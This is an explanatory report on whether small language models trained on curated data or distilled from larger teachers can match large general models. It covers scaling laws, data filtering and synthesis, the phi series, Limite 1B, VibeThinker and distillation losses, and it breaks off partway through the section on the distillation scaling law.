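# Can small models trained on curated data, alone or in groups, match large general models, and what would that mean for safety?

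## What would it mean for a small model to match a large one?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. By predicting one token after another, it can produce an answer, a proof or a working program. Its predictions depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of real text, and each time an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used web text in which 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

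For years the most capable models were also among the largest, and few companies could afford to train them. Some researchers think small models can do the same work if their makers choose the training data carefully, train them on a larger model's outputs, or combine many of them. If they were right, capable AI would be cheap and widespread, and safety rules that target large models would not cover some of it.

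No fixed parameter count makes a model "small". *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip maker Nvidia, defines a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. In 2026 the limit is closer to a few tens of billions.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

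Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). A simple count gives a good estimate. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a pass through a model with N parameters costs about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a second pass, in reverse. It costs about twice as much because, as *CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open coding model, explains, the calculation has to cover the inputs of each layer as well as its parameters. The total is six operations per parameter per token, so for D tokens

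C ≈ 6ND

Published compute figures differ in which training stages they count, and the differences can matter when two models are close. For example, *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics model with 1.04 billion parameters that was trained on 237 billion tokens in its main run. That run took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 1.04 × 10⁹ × 2.37 × 10¹¹). The paper reports a total of 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP because it also counts some later training on worked solutions, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

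The 6ND shortcut is sound. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a full count of operations for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10%.

### What the scaling law predicts

Researchers track training by the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5%. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

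L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Because the exponents are so low, both penalties shrink slowly. Doubling the model's size removes about a fifth of the size penalty, and doubling the text removes slightly less than a fifth of the data penalty.

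Putting some actual sizes into the formula gives the following.

| Parameters and tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 billion, 237 billion tokens | 0.35 | 0.27 | 2.31 |
| 1.04 billion, unlimited tokens | 0.35 | 0 | 2.04 |
| 280 billion, 300 billion tokens (Gopher) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

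The last two rows show the original test. Hoffmann and colleagues used about as much compute to train Chinchilla as DeepMind had used for Gopher, its large model of the time. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size but trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better. Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into size, so that ten times the compute would go to a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow together, at around 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers deliberately go far past it for this reason, to get a small model that is cheap to use. Limite 1B was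 trained on about 228 tokens per parameter.

The second row suggests that small models can't catch up just by training on more of the same kind of text. Even with unlimited text, a model of about one billion parameters would have a loss of 2.04, which is worse than both Gopher's and Chinchilla's. Unlimited text is far outside the range of the fit, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But in the formula, more data can't reduce the part of the loss that comes from a model's small size.

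The constants are specific to one kind of text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), for instance, fits a new set for each dataset. Better data might make each token more useful, which would shrink the last term. Or it might change the text that the model has to predict, in which case E and A would change too.

In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) add a quality score Q, between 0 and 1, to the last term, so that the data penalty becomes B/(D^β Q^γ). To fit it, they trained small models on up to 10 billion tokens of web text, with up to half of the samples corrupted by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. They found β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. Because the two are nearly equal, a corpus with half its samples corrupted is worth about half as many clean tokens. Subramanyam and colleagues describe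 the damage as milder than this, but they interpret γ alone, and the equivalent amount of clean data depends on γ/β.

They also conclude that cleaner data can substitute for parameters. This follows from the formula, not from the experiments, which used only one model size for each task. Even in the formula, data quality affects only the data penalty, so the floor of 2.04 doesn't change. Repeating or paraphrasing a corpus to stretch it doesn't change the floor either. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) counts each repeated or paraphrased token as between zero and one fresh token, which again affects only the data penalty.

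The stronger case for curated data depends on changing the text the model is trained on. A corpus of worked mathematics problems has its own E and A, and a loss on it is not comparable with a loss on general web text. The 2022 constants therefore do not determine how a small model that uses all its parameters for mathematics would compare, at mathematics, with a large model that uses its parameters for many subjects.

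### Mixtures of experts

In the models above, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture of experts has many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small router inside the model sends each token through only a few of them. Developers train the experts together as parts of one model, not as separate specialists. Such a model has two sizes, total and active. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), has 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token.

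Whether a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, counts as small depends on whether compute or memory is the constraint. The compute estimate uses the active count, so each token takes about as much arithmetic as in an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Memory depends on the total, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 35 gigabytes instead of 3. Neither count is obviously the right N for the scaling law. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) proposes measuring compute by what an ordinary model would need for the same work, and counting the saving as efficiency. By that measure, a mixture of experts is a large model that runs more efficiently. A claim that "a 3-billion-parameter model" equals one ten times its size may therefore depend a good deal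 on which parameters are counted.

### Compute spent on answering

Models use compute when they run as well as when they are trained. A model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to write a token, so a small model can write far more text than a large one with the same compute, and longer written reasoning often improves the answer. Prignano and colleagues tested an intermediate version of Limite 1B on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. With the same parameters, it solved 8% of the problems when it answered in the ordinary way and 34% when the prompt ended with a marker that opens a passage of reasoning.

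The finished model writes about 30,000 tokens per AIME problem, or roughly 6 × 10¹³ operations. A model with 70 billion parameters would use that up in about 440 tokens. (Both figures leave out the extra work of referring back to earlier text, which grows with length.)

Another way to use the compute is to make more attempts. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, if the attempts are independent. The extra attempts help only when a verifier, a program or model that checks answers, can pick out the right one.

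These factors make loss a weaker guide to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt loss as a shared measure of progress, and published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) to promote this. But in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two models in those figures, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss after the main training run. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. It is hard to separate the effect of training from that of longer answers because, as the research institute Epoch AI notes, heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more compute at answering time all arrived within a few months of one another. Progress did not speed up on one of Epoch AI's four measures, in which models had no outside tools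 and only five attempts at submitting working code.

Good later training and long answers can make a small model perform much better than expected for its size, but large models can have both too.

### Four senses of "match"

The easiest way for a small model to match a large one is to get the same score on one test. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* cites xLAM-2-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling, which means issuing correctly formed commands to other software. That result is useful to anyone who needs tool calling, but it doesn't show whether xLAM-2-8B matches the larger models at anything else.

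Matching a large model's breadth is much harder. Chinchilla matched Gopher's, scoring higher in 51 of 57 exam subjects and lower in four, and it did worse on only four of 62 tasks in a second collection. But Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and used as much training compute as Gopher. Limite 1B performs about as well as models with about 30 billion parameters on contest mathematics, but when a user asked for a simple explanation of photosynthesis, it replied with a line about cells dividing.

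A third sense is equal quality at equal cost. The Nvidia paper puts the cost of serving a 7-billion-parameter model at 10 to 30 times below that of one with 70 to 175 billion. That saving is roughly per token, so a small model that needs thirty times as many tokens to reach the same answer saves nothing and keeps the user waiting longer. The cost per solved problem would be a better comparison, but benchmark tables rarely include it.

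Finally, a small model may reach a large one's level some months later. According to the Nvidia paper, the SmolLM2 models, which have at most 1.7 billion parameters, match models of up to 14 billion parameters from their own time and 70-billion-parameter models from two years before. The paper also quotes its opponents' view that the larger model always performs better within one generation. Both claims can be true because better training methods help models of all sizes. A new small model can overtake an old large one while still trailing a new large one.

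The size of the gap left by such a delay depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss on a fixed set of code fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since early 2026. A two-year delay meant a gap of about 0.04 at the earlier pace and would mean a gap of about 0.31 at the new one. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main training runs for two years and then applied its accumulated research all at once. If so, part of the jump is a one-off, and the new pace may not last.

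### Three claims that people run together

One claim is that a single small model can match a large one. The scaling law is evidence against this for general text, at least when both models are from the same generation. Anyone defending the claim therefore has to limit it to a narrower task or compare a newer small model with an older large one.

Another claim is that many specialists can replace a generalist. Each specialist needs to match the large model only on its own task, but something has to send every request to the right specialist and handle requests that fit none. The Nvidia paper defends a version of this claim for AI agents, systems that work in steps and use tools, arguing that most of their steps are narrow and repetitive. It still keeps a large model for open-ended conversation and general reasoning, so it defends only partial replacement.

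The remaining claim is that a group exceeds its members. Prignano and colleagues imagine a controller that hands mathematical questions to many copies of Limite 1B and combines the promising lines of work. Such a group could beat each of its copies and still fall well short of a large model, as it would if each copy solved 60% of some set of problems, the group 70% and the large model 90%. The ten-point gain would not by itself show emergence, an ability of the whole that its parts lack, because a single copy given the same total compute and more attempts might have gained as much.

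## How far can better training data make up for a smaller model?

The scaling law leaves developers one way to get more from a small model, which is to change the text it has to predict so that all its parameters go to one kind of work. Since 2023 several teams have tried this, and their models have done far better on mathematics and short programs than their size would suggest. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the data, because larger models wrote much of the "curated data" and most of the teams also changed the architecture, the later training or both.

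### How developers curate data

Most pipelines begin by discarding text. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) started with 35 billion tokens of public code to train phi-1, a small Microsoft model that writes Python. Much of that code was boilerplate, or fragments that made no sense without other files. The researchers had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 files by how much a beginner could learn from them, trained a simple classifier to predict the ratings of the rest, and kept about 6 billion tokens. Filters like this can favour some subjects over others. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) found that theirs favoured science and technology, and built a separate filter to keep good pages on art, history and travel.

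Developers then have to decide how much of each source to use. In *MobileLLM-R1*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured what each source contributed by retraining the model without it. Removing FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, did the most damage, lowering performance in mathematics and code as well as general knowledge. Code also helped mathematics more than mathematical web pages helped code. So training mainly on data about one skill may not be the best way to teach that skill.

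Rewriting changes a text's form but keeps its content. Abdin and colleagues give two reasons to rewrite training data. First, people often put the answer at the top of a written solution, where a model that writes from left to right has almost no chance of predicting it. A rewritten solution can reach the answer step by step. Second, if a fact appears only in forum posts, the model learns to associate it with forum posts and is less likely to mention it in a chat.

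Developers also have models write new training material, such as textbooks, exercises and problems. A model given the same request many times writes nearly the same textbook each time, so Gunasekar and colleagues varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and the function names in each exercise. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues made about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text in 50 broad types. In one of their methods, a model read existing code and wrote an instruction that might have produced it, and they kept the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction was close to the original. But they found that the model learned substantially more from questions written by people than from synthetic ones, and that small errors in the source text could badly damage whatever a model wrote from it.

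Where possible, a program checks the answers. For the mathematics model Limite 1B, Prignano and colleagues had a language model write a problem, an answer and a short program that computes the answer. They ran the program again in a separate environment and kept the problem only if the two answers agreed. For questions without a trustworthy answer, Abdin and colleagues used the most common answer among several attempts. This check is weaker because a model can make the same mistake every time.

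Developers must remove test questions from the training data, or the scores mean little. They usually delete training items that share a run of words with a test question. Prignano and colleagues added a second pass to find items with similar meaning, because a paraphrase may not share a long run of words with the original.

Finally, developers choose problems of the right difficulty, which matters most in reinforcement learning. Limite 1B makes eight attempts at each problem, and an attempt scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This happens in 43% of groups for a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but in fewer than 1% for a problem it solves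 half the time. The variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem, so it is highest at p = 0.5.

Prignano and colleagues therefore measured the model's success rate on each kind of problem and favoured those near 50%. For VibeThinker-1.5B, a model from the Chinese company Weibo, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, put the same preference into the training formula. Each problem gets the weight

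w = exp(−λD), where D = p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)

D measures how far the model's success rate on a problem is from one half, and λ sets how quickly the problem's weight falls as D grows. With λ = 1, a problem that the model solves nine times in ten gets about 0.69 of the full weight. The most useful problems change as the model improves, so developers have to keep measuring its success rates.

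### From phi-1 to phi-4

phi-1 has 1.3 billion parameters. Gunasekar and colleagues trained it for about eight passes over 7 billion tokens, made up of the filtered code and a smaller set of textbooks that GPT-3.5 had written. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further on a specialised set, here 180 million tokens of Python exercises and solutions, also from GPT-3.5. phi-1 solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training, solved 33.6%, and GPT-3.5 itself 47%.

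The cleanest evidence about data comes from the same paper's models with 350 million parameters. Trained on unfiltered code, such a model stopped improving at 12.2% on HumanEval, even after about 200 billion tokens. Filtered code raised the score to 17.7% with far less training, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. Training on the exercises as well produced phi-1-small, which scored 45%. Better data thus added more than 30 points on this test, while nearly quadrupling the model's size with the same data added only about six.

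Most of those 30 points came from the exercises, though, which, like the test, give the model a description of a function to complete. Gunasekar and colleagues deleted exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, up to 40% of the set, and trained the model again. Its score fell to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% they measured for StarCoder with a helpful prompt. But on the 48 test problems that had no close match in the original exercises, the retrained phi-1 solved 13 and StarCoder solved 15. The researchers also wrote 50 unusual new problems and had GPT-4 grade the solutions. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%. phi-1 seems to have beaten a model twelve times its size on familiar problems and equalled it on unfamiliar ones, which is still remarkable for a model with so little training.

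phi-4, a general model with 14 billion parameters, applied the method on a much larger scale, with about 10 trillion tokens of training. It has the same size as its predecessor phi-3 and almost the same architecture, so data and later training explain most of the difference between them. On MATH, a set of contest problems, the score rose from 44.6% to 80.4%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 31.2% to 56.1%. Both scores are higher than those of GPT-4o, the model that served as its teacher. phi-4 also outscored much larger models on the November 2024 AMC contests, which took place after Abdin and colleagues had finished collecting data.

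On SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions, phi-4 scored 3.0%, down from 7.6% for phi-3, while GPT-4o scored 39.4%. Training on synthetic text may be one cause. During development, Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model entirely on synthetic text. It scored 12 points higher than phi-3 on HumanEval, a coding test, but almost 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a trivia test. Mixing in rewritten web pages halved the TriviaQA loss. They settled on 40% synthetic text, 15% web pages, 15% rewritten web pages, 20% code and 10% books, papers and similar sources, accepting slightly lower scores on other tests so that the model would retain more facts.

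After phi-4, work on small reasoning models moved towards long worked solutions and reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues built VibeThinker-1.5B from an existing open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they first fine-tuned on worked solutions. For each of algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, they kept the version whose repeated attempts most often included a right answer, rather than the one with the best single answers. They then averaged the parameters of these versions. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can only strengthen a good solution if the model sometimes produces it. Training raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME from 4.3% to 74.4%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, had scored 70.0%.

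The advertised training cost of $7,800 covers only these later stages and excludes what Alibaba spent on the starting model. But the scores held up when Prignano and colleagues tested VibeThinker-1.5B again. It got 72.9% on the same contest and 70.9% on the 2026 AIME, which did not exist when Weibo released the model.

### Limite 1B, stage by stage

Limite 1B, released in the autumn of 2026, is the most extreme attempt so far. Prignano and colleagues trained it from scratch. Its main training text was 46% questions with answers, 19% synthetic textbooks, lecture notes and lessons, and 35% filtered web pages, about two-fifths of them rewritten. The team included the web pages mainly to expose the model to varied language. There were hundreds of billions of tokens, too many to check in full, so the team took random samples from each source, had a language model look for errors and work out the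 answers again, and used the estimated error rate to decide whether to include the source.

After this stage, the base model solved only 17% of the 2026 AIME problems when prompted to reason. The large improvement came from distillation, which trains a small model on a teacher's outputs. The teacher, a later Weibo model called VibeThinker-3B with 3 billion parameters, wrote 5.5 million solutions, about 26 billion tokens. At each position, Limite learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. Prignano and colleagues discarded damaged problems and solutions with the wrong final answer. They also discarded solutions in which the teacher had given up and guessed, which they found by searching for phrases such as "I'll just go with". Some published answers are wrong, so a second model reviewed the rejected solutions and recovered 18% of their tokens.

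After distillation, the AIME score was 82%. Part of the increase came from longer answers, because the base model was limited to about 8,000 tokens per problem and the distilled model could write up to 127,000. Five more stages followed. The table gives scores in percent, all measured with the 127,000-token limit. The Apex Shortlist is a set of harder olympiad problems, and ArXivMath uses questions from recent research papers.

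| Model after | AIME 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath | Tokens per AIME answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 81.8 | 25.3 | 20.5 | 24,200 |
| Preference training | 91.3 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 32,800 |
| First reinforcement learning run | 88.5 | 35.2 | 26.1 | 19,500 |
| Second reinforcement learning run | 87.0 | 30.1 | 25.9 | 18,400 |
| Fine-tuning on weak areas | 91.4 | 43.4 | 23.5 | 21,100 |
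| Third reinforcement learning run | 94.0 | 50.8 | 25.1 | 29,900 |

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same problem and makes the better one more probable. The next two stages, both reinforcement learning, lowered the AIME score by about four points but cut answer length by more than 40%. In the report's main table, where the early models are limited to 61,440 tokens, the first of these two stages appears to add four points on AIME and almost twelve on Apex. Much of that gain seems to come from the limit, since shorter answers are more likely to finish within it.

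When the second run stopped making progress, Prignano and colleagues looked for the areas of mathematics where the model was weakest and generated new problems there. Some of the solutions came from Limite itself, and the rest came from two newer models, one with 27 billion parameters. This added 13 points on Apex, more than any other stage after distillation. They explain that reinforcement learning in their setting seems mostly to reinforce what a model can already do, so new abilities had to come from elsewhere. The last run used a second network to estimate the chance of success at each point in a solution, which helped separate good steps from bad ones during training. This run added another seven points on Apex, and the answers became considerably longer.

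The finished model scores 94.01% on the 2026 AIME with 1.71 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute. Phi-4's main training run took about 500 times as much by the 6ND formula. But the figure for Limite leaves out the compute used to train its teachers. Qwen3-32B, for example, generated the preferred answers for preference training. If that model trained on the full 36 trillion tokens that Zhao and colleagues give for Qwen3, its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,000 times Limite's total. Anyone can download Qwen3-32B, so Prignano and colleagues needed little compute themselves, but their result still depends on someone having trained large models first.

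Here are some of the final results, in percent. HMMT is a student contest run by Harvard and MIT. The scores for GLM 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from a public leaderboard or the developers.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Apex Shortlist | ArXivMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limite 1B | 1 billion | 94.0 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 25.1 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 93.9 | 79.0 | 46.4 | 29.8 |
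| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 90.4 | 70.4 | 30.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 billion | 89.2 | 77.1 | 40.2 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 753 billion | 99.2 | 92.5 | 68.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not disclosed | 91.7 | 86.4 | 66.5 | not reported |

AIME is now too easy to separate these models. Limite beats Gemini 3 Pro on AIME but trails it by almost 16 points on Apex. The contest scores support the comparison with 30-billion-parameter models. Limite also beats its main teacher, because it learned mostly from the teacher's correct solutions and then had further training.

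The ranking changes on research-level questions, where Limite scores below VibeThinker-3B and well below Gemma-4-31B. GLM 5.2 scores more than twice as high as Limite. In the table of stages, Limite's Apex score doubled between distillation and the final model, but its score on the research-level ArXivMath questions rose by less than five points, all of it before the second reinforcement learning run. Prignano and colleagues note that Limite may lack knowledge of the mathematical literature, which would explain at least part of its weakness on these questions. It may also struggle with formal proofs.

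Limite's team says that outside mathematics the model may misread a request or answer a loosely related mathematical question instead. Even within mathematics, its performance depended on format. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, the base model solved 81% when it answered in the ordinary way and 46% when prompted to reason. The team suspects that the worked examples in the prompt were a poor fit because they came from a harder test.

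### Data, architecture or teacher?

Limite does not show how much of this is due to data, because Prignano and colleagues do not report training the same model on ordinary text. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a better-controlled comparison in *HRM-Text*. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 40 billion distinct tokens for about $1,500. Its architecture is recurrent, so each token passes through the same layers several times and the model does more computation without more parameters. It was trained only on instructions and responses, with no ordinary web pages.

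Wang and colleagues started with a standard architecture and introduced their changes one at a time, while keeping the data and training compute fixed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects.

| Change | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, predicts every token | 40.6 | 35.4 |
| Learns only to predict the response | 47.7 | 47.0 |
| Can also read the instruction in both directions | 53.2 | 48.4 |
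| Recurrent architecture | 60.7 | 56.2 |

So about 20 points on each test came from changes other than data. In the same paper, Gemma 3 4B, which trained on 4 trillion tokens, scored 24.2% on MATH and 59.6% on MMLU. The plain 1-billion-parameter model in the top row, trained on suitable data, was already well ahead of it in mathematics but 19 points behind in general knowledge. Some of the lead in mathematics may come from format, since a model trained only on questions and answers has had a lot of practice at the kind of response tests require.

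MobileLLM-R1 illustrates what selection can achieve with public data across several subjects. Zhao and colleagues assembled about 2 trillion tokens of good text and drew 4.2 trillion training tokens from it, with some repetition. Their 950-million-parameter model scored 15.5% on AIME, while OLMo-2, a somewhat larger model also trained on open data, scored 0.6%. Zhao's model also equalled or beat Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with only 11.7% of the training tokens. But its AIME score is far below Limite's 94%, even though Limite is almost the same size and used about one-eighteenth as many tokens in its main run. The AIME years and test conditions may differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Most of it probably comes from Limite's concentration on mathematics, its teachers, its reinforcement learning and its very long answers.

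*From Weeks to Hours* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was meant to show the importance of selecting training data, but it also gives the clearest evidence that the teacher model matters. Its method, SFTProbe, chooses which problems the teacher should solve before the teacher has written full solutions. The teacher first writes only the first 100 tokens of a solution to each problem. SFTProbe shifts the student's parameters slightly and measures the student's loss on those tokens, which tracks how hard the problem is. It drops the easy problems, then uses losses on the first 1,000 tokens to group similar solutions and samples evenly from the groups. With 5,000 examples chosen this way, a 7-billion-parameter student did as well on mathematics as a model trained on 89,000 examples from an earlier project, OpenThoughts.

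QwQ-32B wrote the solutions in the 5,000-example set and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those in the 89,000-example set, so the comparison doesn't show that 5,000 good examples are worth 89,000 ordinary ones. Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of the teacher separately, by having six teachers solve the same 1,000 randomly chosen problems and training the student on each set of solutions. Changing only the teacher moved the student's average score by 29 points, from 14.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, the largest teacher, to 43.6% with QwQ-32B.

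When every method chose 1,000 examples from the same pool of medical solutions, SFTProbe beat the best other method by 1.1 points with one student model and roughly matched it with another. Selection did help compared with picking at random in a related medical experiment, where 1,000 chosen examples closed 76% of the gap between training on 1,000 random examples and training on the full set of 23,000. But someone with a limited budget would probably do better to try several teacher models first and refine the selection later.

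The effects of data, teacher and reinforcement learning are hard to separate, because a teacher's solutions are data and reinforcement learning produces new data from the model's own attempts. The experiments still suggest a rough order for contest mathematics. Good worked solutions from a suitable teacher give the largest gain. Architecture and training objective can add a good deal when the budget is tiny. Reinforcement learning has the most variable effect. In Limite's case, two of three runs mainly shortened the answers.

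### Why mathematics is the favourable case

Almost every step in these pipelines relies on knowing whether an answer is right, so that developers can discard a teacher's mistakes, reward good attempts, find problems of medium difficulty and notice which topics need more work. A contest problem has one short answer that a program can check instantly, and programs can produce almost unlimited new problems of the same kind. Code is nearly as convenient, because it either passes its tests or fails. VibeThinker-1.5B went from 0% to 51.1% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. This approach also seems to work for contest physics. Jin and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on recent physics olympiads from 3.6 to 9.8, about level with a 30-billion-parameter specialist that had reached silver-medal standard.

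The advantage shrinks where checking is harder, even within mathematics. A proof has no final number to compare, so Prignano and colleagues had to use a language model to judge their synthetic proofs. They trained on only a small set of proofs.

*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) offers a different explanation, the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that reasoning consists of a fairly small set of procedures that fit into few parameters, while knowledge of the world consists of many separate facts that need many parameters. The paper places VibeThinker-3B in the same performance band as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on checkable reasoning tasks. That is generous, given the 20-point gap to Gemini 3 Pro on the Apex Shortlist, but the general pattern fits the hypothesis. VibeThinker-1.5B beat DeepSeek-R1 on AIME but trailed it by 25 points on GPQA, which depends much more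 on specialist knowledge.

Most of these results fit both explanations, because contest mathematics is both easy to check and light on facts. Trivia can separate them, because it depends on facts but has short answers that a program can check as easily as a number. If checking were all that mattered, curated data should have helped with trivia too. Yet Abdin and colleagues' synthetic data, which improved code and mathematics, made their model much worse at trivia. Being easy to check is probably necessary for gains as large as Limite's, but the subject also has to be one in which a model can work out most of what it needs.

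## What does a small model gain by learning from a larger one?

Distillation, or training on a teacher model's outputs, gave small models their biggest improvement in contest mathematics. The student can be trained on the teacher's finished answers, its probabilities for each token, or its corrections to the student's own work. The choice affects how much training costs and what the student learns.

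### Three ways to teach a student

The simplest method uses only the teacher's written answers. The teacher answers a large set of questions, developers throw out the bad answers, and the student trains on the rest as it would on any other text. This works even if developers can reach the teacher only through a paid service, and whether or not its owner permits it.

Developers who can run the teacher themselves can also use its probabilities for every possible next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's probabilities p:

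KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x, and it is zero only when the student agrees with the teacher exactly. Suppose a text begins "She spread her toast with". The teacher gives butter a probability of 0.7, jam 0.2 and honey 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

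Training pushes the student's score for each token up or down by the difference between the target probability and the student's own. In this example, the push is +0.2 for butter and −0.1 each for jam and honey, and it stops once the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the student were trained only on the word "butter", the target would be 1 for butter and 0 for the rest, and the pushes would be +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. That target contains no information that jam is also reasonable, or twice as likely as honey.

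The student could still learn this from many examples. The next word would be jam or honey in some of them, and the pushes would average out to the same +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. Training on text sampled from the teacher therefore leads towards the same goal as training on the full probabilities, as Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* points out, but with more noise.

Both methods train the student only on text that the teacher wrote. If the student later makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from a context it never saw in training, which makes further mistakes more likely. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by having the student write an attempt and the teacher score every token. The penalty for a token is ln q(x) − ln p(x). In the toast example, the penalty is 0.69 for "honey" and −0.34, a reward, for "butter". Averaged over the student's own choices,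 the penalty is about 0.092, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with p and q exchanged.

Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it usually gives one score for the whole attempt, while a teacher can show where the attempt went wrong. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a student model with 4 billion parameters answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that led to the mistake but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

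The extra detail saves a lot of compute. Thinking Machines Lab quotes figures from Alibaba's Qwen team, which started with a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab then used on-policy distillation to take an 8-billion-parameter model from 60% to 70%. It estimates that reaching 70% by training on more written answers would have taken 9 times as much compute if the answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

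### The distillation scaling law

These savings leave open whether a teacher can raise the limit that size puts on a small model's performance. The largest controlled test is *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), which trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some experiments varied the student's size and training data while keeping the teacher fixed, and others varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not directly from the token that actually came next in the text.

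They fitted this formula for the student's final loss L_S:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T/(d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens used to distill it. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%. It leaves out the teacher's size and training data because they affected the student's loss only through L_T.

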